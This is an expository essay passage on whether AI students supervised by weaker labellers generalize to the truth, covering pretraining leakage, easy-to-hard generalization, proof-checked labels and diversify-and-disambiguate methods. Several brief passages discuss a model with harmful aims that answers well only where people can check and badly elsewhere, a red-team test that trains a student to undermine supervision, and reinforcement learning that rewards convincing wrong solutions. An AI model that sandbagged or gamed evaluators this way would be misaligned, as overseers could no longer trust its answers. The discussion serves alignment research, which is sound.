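There is a rival overhypothesis, however. People who could do the tasks well wrote much of the text that the students read in pretraining. Perhaps the labels only make the student aware of what the task is, and it then answers as well as the people who wrote that text. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. The two overhypotheses make the same predictions until the supervisor is as capable as the best human authors:

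| Supervisor | If students go beyond any supervisor | If students return to the level of their pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| A child of ten | correct answers | correct answers |
| A university student | correct answers | correct answers |
| The best human experts | correct answers | the experts' answers, including their mistakes |

Experiments in the first two rows cannot distinguish them, however many supervisors are tested. Distinguishing them requires cases where the true answer is better than any answer in the pretraining text.

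The experiment with AlexNet is some evidence against leakage, since the student improved on its supervisor after pretraining on images without labels. This shows that a student does not need to have seen the answers in pretraining. But the experiment does not show that a student can go beyond what people know, because people can easily say what is in the pictures and supplied the labels used to score the student.

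A more direct test would be to pretrain a model only on text from before some discovery, train it on the judgements of people from that time, and ask it questions that the discovery later settled. If it gave the correct answers instead of the ones accepted at the time, leakage could not explain the result. Such a test would be expensive, and the experimenters would have to exclude every later document that mentioned the discovery. They would also need questions that the model could answer by reasoning from what it had read, since otherwise a wrong answer would show only that it lacked the information.

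Small models also make different mistakes from people. Burns and colleagues suggest that later experiments could use labels from children in the third year of school, aged eight or nine. This would show whether student models can ignore typical human errors, although the pretraining text would still contain the correct answers.

A further weakness is that researchers use known answers to choose their training methods. Burns and colleagues compared their students' answers with the correct ones many times while improving their methods. To reduce the risk of choosing methods that happened to suit particular tests, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Engineers can do the same on tasks with known answers, but if nobody can check the answers to a task, they have to choose the method that works best on other tasks and assume it is also best for this one.

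### From easy questions to hard ones

Engineers can train the student only on questions easy enough for the supervisor to label correctly, and hope that it will also answer harder ones correctly. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. The student then has no mistakes to copy, and because every training question is within the competence region, the truth concept and the supervisor concept fit the labels equally well.

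Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used language models with up to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which ranged from science for eight-year-olds to university-level science and mathematics. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including the school year of a question. To see how much easy examples helped, they compared a model trained on them with an untrained model and with one trained on hard examples, and tested all three on hard questions:

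share recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

If accuracy were 50% at baseline, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training would recover 80% of the benefit of hard training. Hase and colleagues usually found that it recovered between 70% and 100%. They also found that easy examples can be the better choice, since people label hard questions less accurately and at greater cost.

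This is encouraging, but the score measures only the benefit of training. In the invented example, the model trained on hard questions still gets 40% of them wrong, so a student could recover 100% of the benefit and still make all the same mistakes. The models were also pretrained on a lot of university-level science, so leakage could explain the result here too.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to evaluate solutions to competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The evaluator learned from human supervision on problems of levels 1 to 3, including judgements of individual steps, and then scored attempts at levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a standard test of 500 problems when the evaluator's scores helped to choose among 1,024 attempts at each. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% after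 reinforcement learning on the evaluator's scores.

The evaluator may therefore recognize good steps in problems harder than those people trained it on. But reinforcement learning also rewards a model for wrong solutions that the evaluator scores highly, as Wen and colleagues found when the reward was human approval. Sun and colleagues could tell that accuracy had improved because they had the answers to the hard problems. Without those answers, they could not have told whether a rising evaluator score meant that the solutions were getting better or only more convincing.

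Later evidence is less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, without using human opinions of difficulty. They found that generalization between difficulty levels is often limited, and that neither easy nor hard training examples gave consistent improvements across the whole range. Their results could differ from Hase and colleagues' in part because a question that people find hard may be easy for a model.

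Questions whose answers people can check are not always easier than questions whose answers they can't. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as research on making AI systems safe. People may be better at judging cryptography only because they have worked on it for longer. Engineers could then train a student on cryptography, where they have reliable labels, and use the student for safety research. The student would have to generalize between subjects instead of from easy problems to hard ones, and Ansh expects that to be easier. He admits that it depends on the subjects, since generalizing from cryptography to another part of computer science seems more promising than generalizing to ethics.

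This answers the worry that a good record on easy questions shows nothing about difficult ones. It does not rule out the split hypothesis, because the student may be able to tell cryptography from safety research. As Ansh points out, a model with harmful aims could answer well in the subject people can check and badly in the other. A model without such aims could also have learned the truth in one subject and common opinion in the other, because its training rewarded those answers.

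Ansh describes a severe test for this danger. One team trains a student to undermine a method of supervision, and another team has to show that the method still works on it. The first team knows the correct answers, so it can measure the failure. Ansh is unsure whether this is a fair test of every method that relies on good generalization. He thinks it probably underestimates many of them, because a student deliberately trained to undermine a method may be unlike any that ordinary training produces.

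### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Because the program only has to check each step, it can confirm a proof too long or too unfamiliar for any person to follow. If the program is sound and the axioms are true, the label "proved" is correct even when no human could have answered the question.

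Such labels allow a test that ordinary human labels do not. Suppose engineers train a student only on mathematicians' judgements about which conjectures are true, then test it on fifty statements that most mathematicians would have judged wrongly but that machine-checked proofs have since settled. These statements are separating cases between the truth and the judgement of a very capable human supervisor, and their labels are reliable. A student that gives mathematicians' opinions would get nearly all fifty wrong. If the student got forty-five right, and none of the proofs had been in its training data, it must have learned something better than expert opinion about conjectures.

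The label applies to the formal statement, though, and someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses what people wanted to know. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a program never pays out more money than an account contains. She formalizes this as "the balance minus the payment is at least zero", using natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The formal statement is therefore true of every program, including one that pays out five pounds from an account containing three. The checker will correctly accept the proof, but the proof doesn't show whether the program ever pays out more than the account contains.

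People can usually catch such a mistake by reading the definitions, which may be much shorter than the proof. This is harder when the statement is complicated. A full definition of "this program is safe to run" would have to cover the machine, the network and everything that other people might do with the program. Engineers can formalize parts of it, such as the claim that a program never writes outside its own memory, but people still have to judge whether those parts together are enough to make the program safe.

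The labels are also incomplete. A statement may be true even if nobody has found a proof, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. Engineers may therefore have labels mostly for the kinds of statement that current methods can settle, which is another non-random sample.

A student's excellent record on formal statements would still fit a new split hypothesis, "the truth where a proof checker can settle the question, and expert opinion elsewhere". The student could reasonably learn this if engineers trained it on proofs in mathematics and on human ratings in everything else. The record would give more reason to trust the student in other parts of mathematics than in medicine or law, where the correct answers depend on evidence and interpretation that no formal proof supplies.

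### Asking about the cases where concepts disagree

Engineers could also train several concepts that fit the same labels, rather than rely on a single student. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their two-stage method needs some unlabelled examples like those the engineers will use the model on.

Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs is standing on grass and every camel is on sand. A model could fit the labels by recognizing either the animal or the ground. In the first stage, the engineers train a network with two or more outputs, each of which must fit all the labels. They also make the outputs as independent as possible on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. They do this by minimizing the mutual information between the outputs, which measures how much knowing one output helps predict another. One output may then depend on the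 animal and another on the ground.

In the second stage, the engineers find a photograph on which the outputs disagree, such as a cow on a beach, and ask a person to label it. The label is evidence for one concept over the other. A few well-chosen questions like this can settle the choice between concepts, which a million more photographs of cows on grass would not do. With eight concepts, three yes-or-no questions could be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining concepts, as in the earlier ten-question example.

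This method applies Goodman's point by having engineers look for cases that would decide between concepts, rather than for a general reason to prefer one. For the supervisor who mislabels whales, one output might learn "mammal" and another "furry land animal" from her labels for dogs, mice, trout and sparrows. The two outputs would disagree about whales, so the engineers would check that case, and a zoologist could give them the correct label.

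However, the method can only compare the concepts it has found. Thousands of concepts may fit the labels, and the truth concept might not be among the outputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that methods of this kind depend heavily on which unlabelled examples the engineers use. They also depend on the network's design and pretraining, and replacing the best choice of these with the second best could reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more outputs did not solve the problem in practice. The student's inductive bias therefore still affects which rival concepts the engineers can compare.

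Mistaken labels cause a different problem. If the supervisor has labelled some whales as non-mammals, an output that must match every label cannot learn "mammal". The engineers would have to train only on labels they trust, or allow each output to mismatch some labels. The second option again requires an assumption about how many labels are wrong.

The person who answers the query also has to know the answer. When one output follows the truth and another follows what careful people would conclude, the two disagree only on questions that careful people get wrong. The method would find the questions the engineers need to ask, but anyone they asked would confidently choose the wrong output. A machine-checked proof could settle some of these queries, as could a later event that reveals the answer, such as a crash or a theft.

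Even without knowing the correct answer, the engineers can treat disagreement among the student's outputs as a warning and not rely on the student for that question. If the outputs all agree and one of them follows the truth, their shared answer is correct. Engineers could then use some answers that nobody can check, but they would first need a reason to believe that one of the outputs follows the truth on those questions. An output's record on checked questions cannot settle that.
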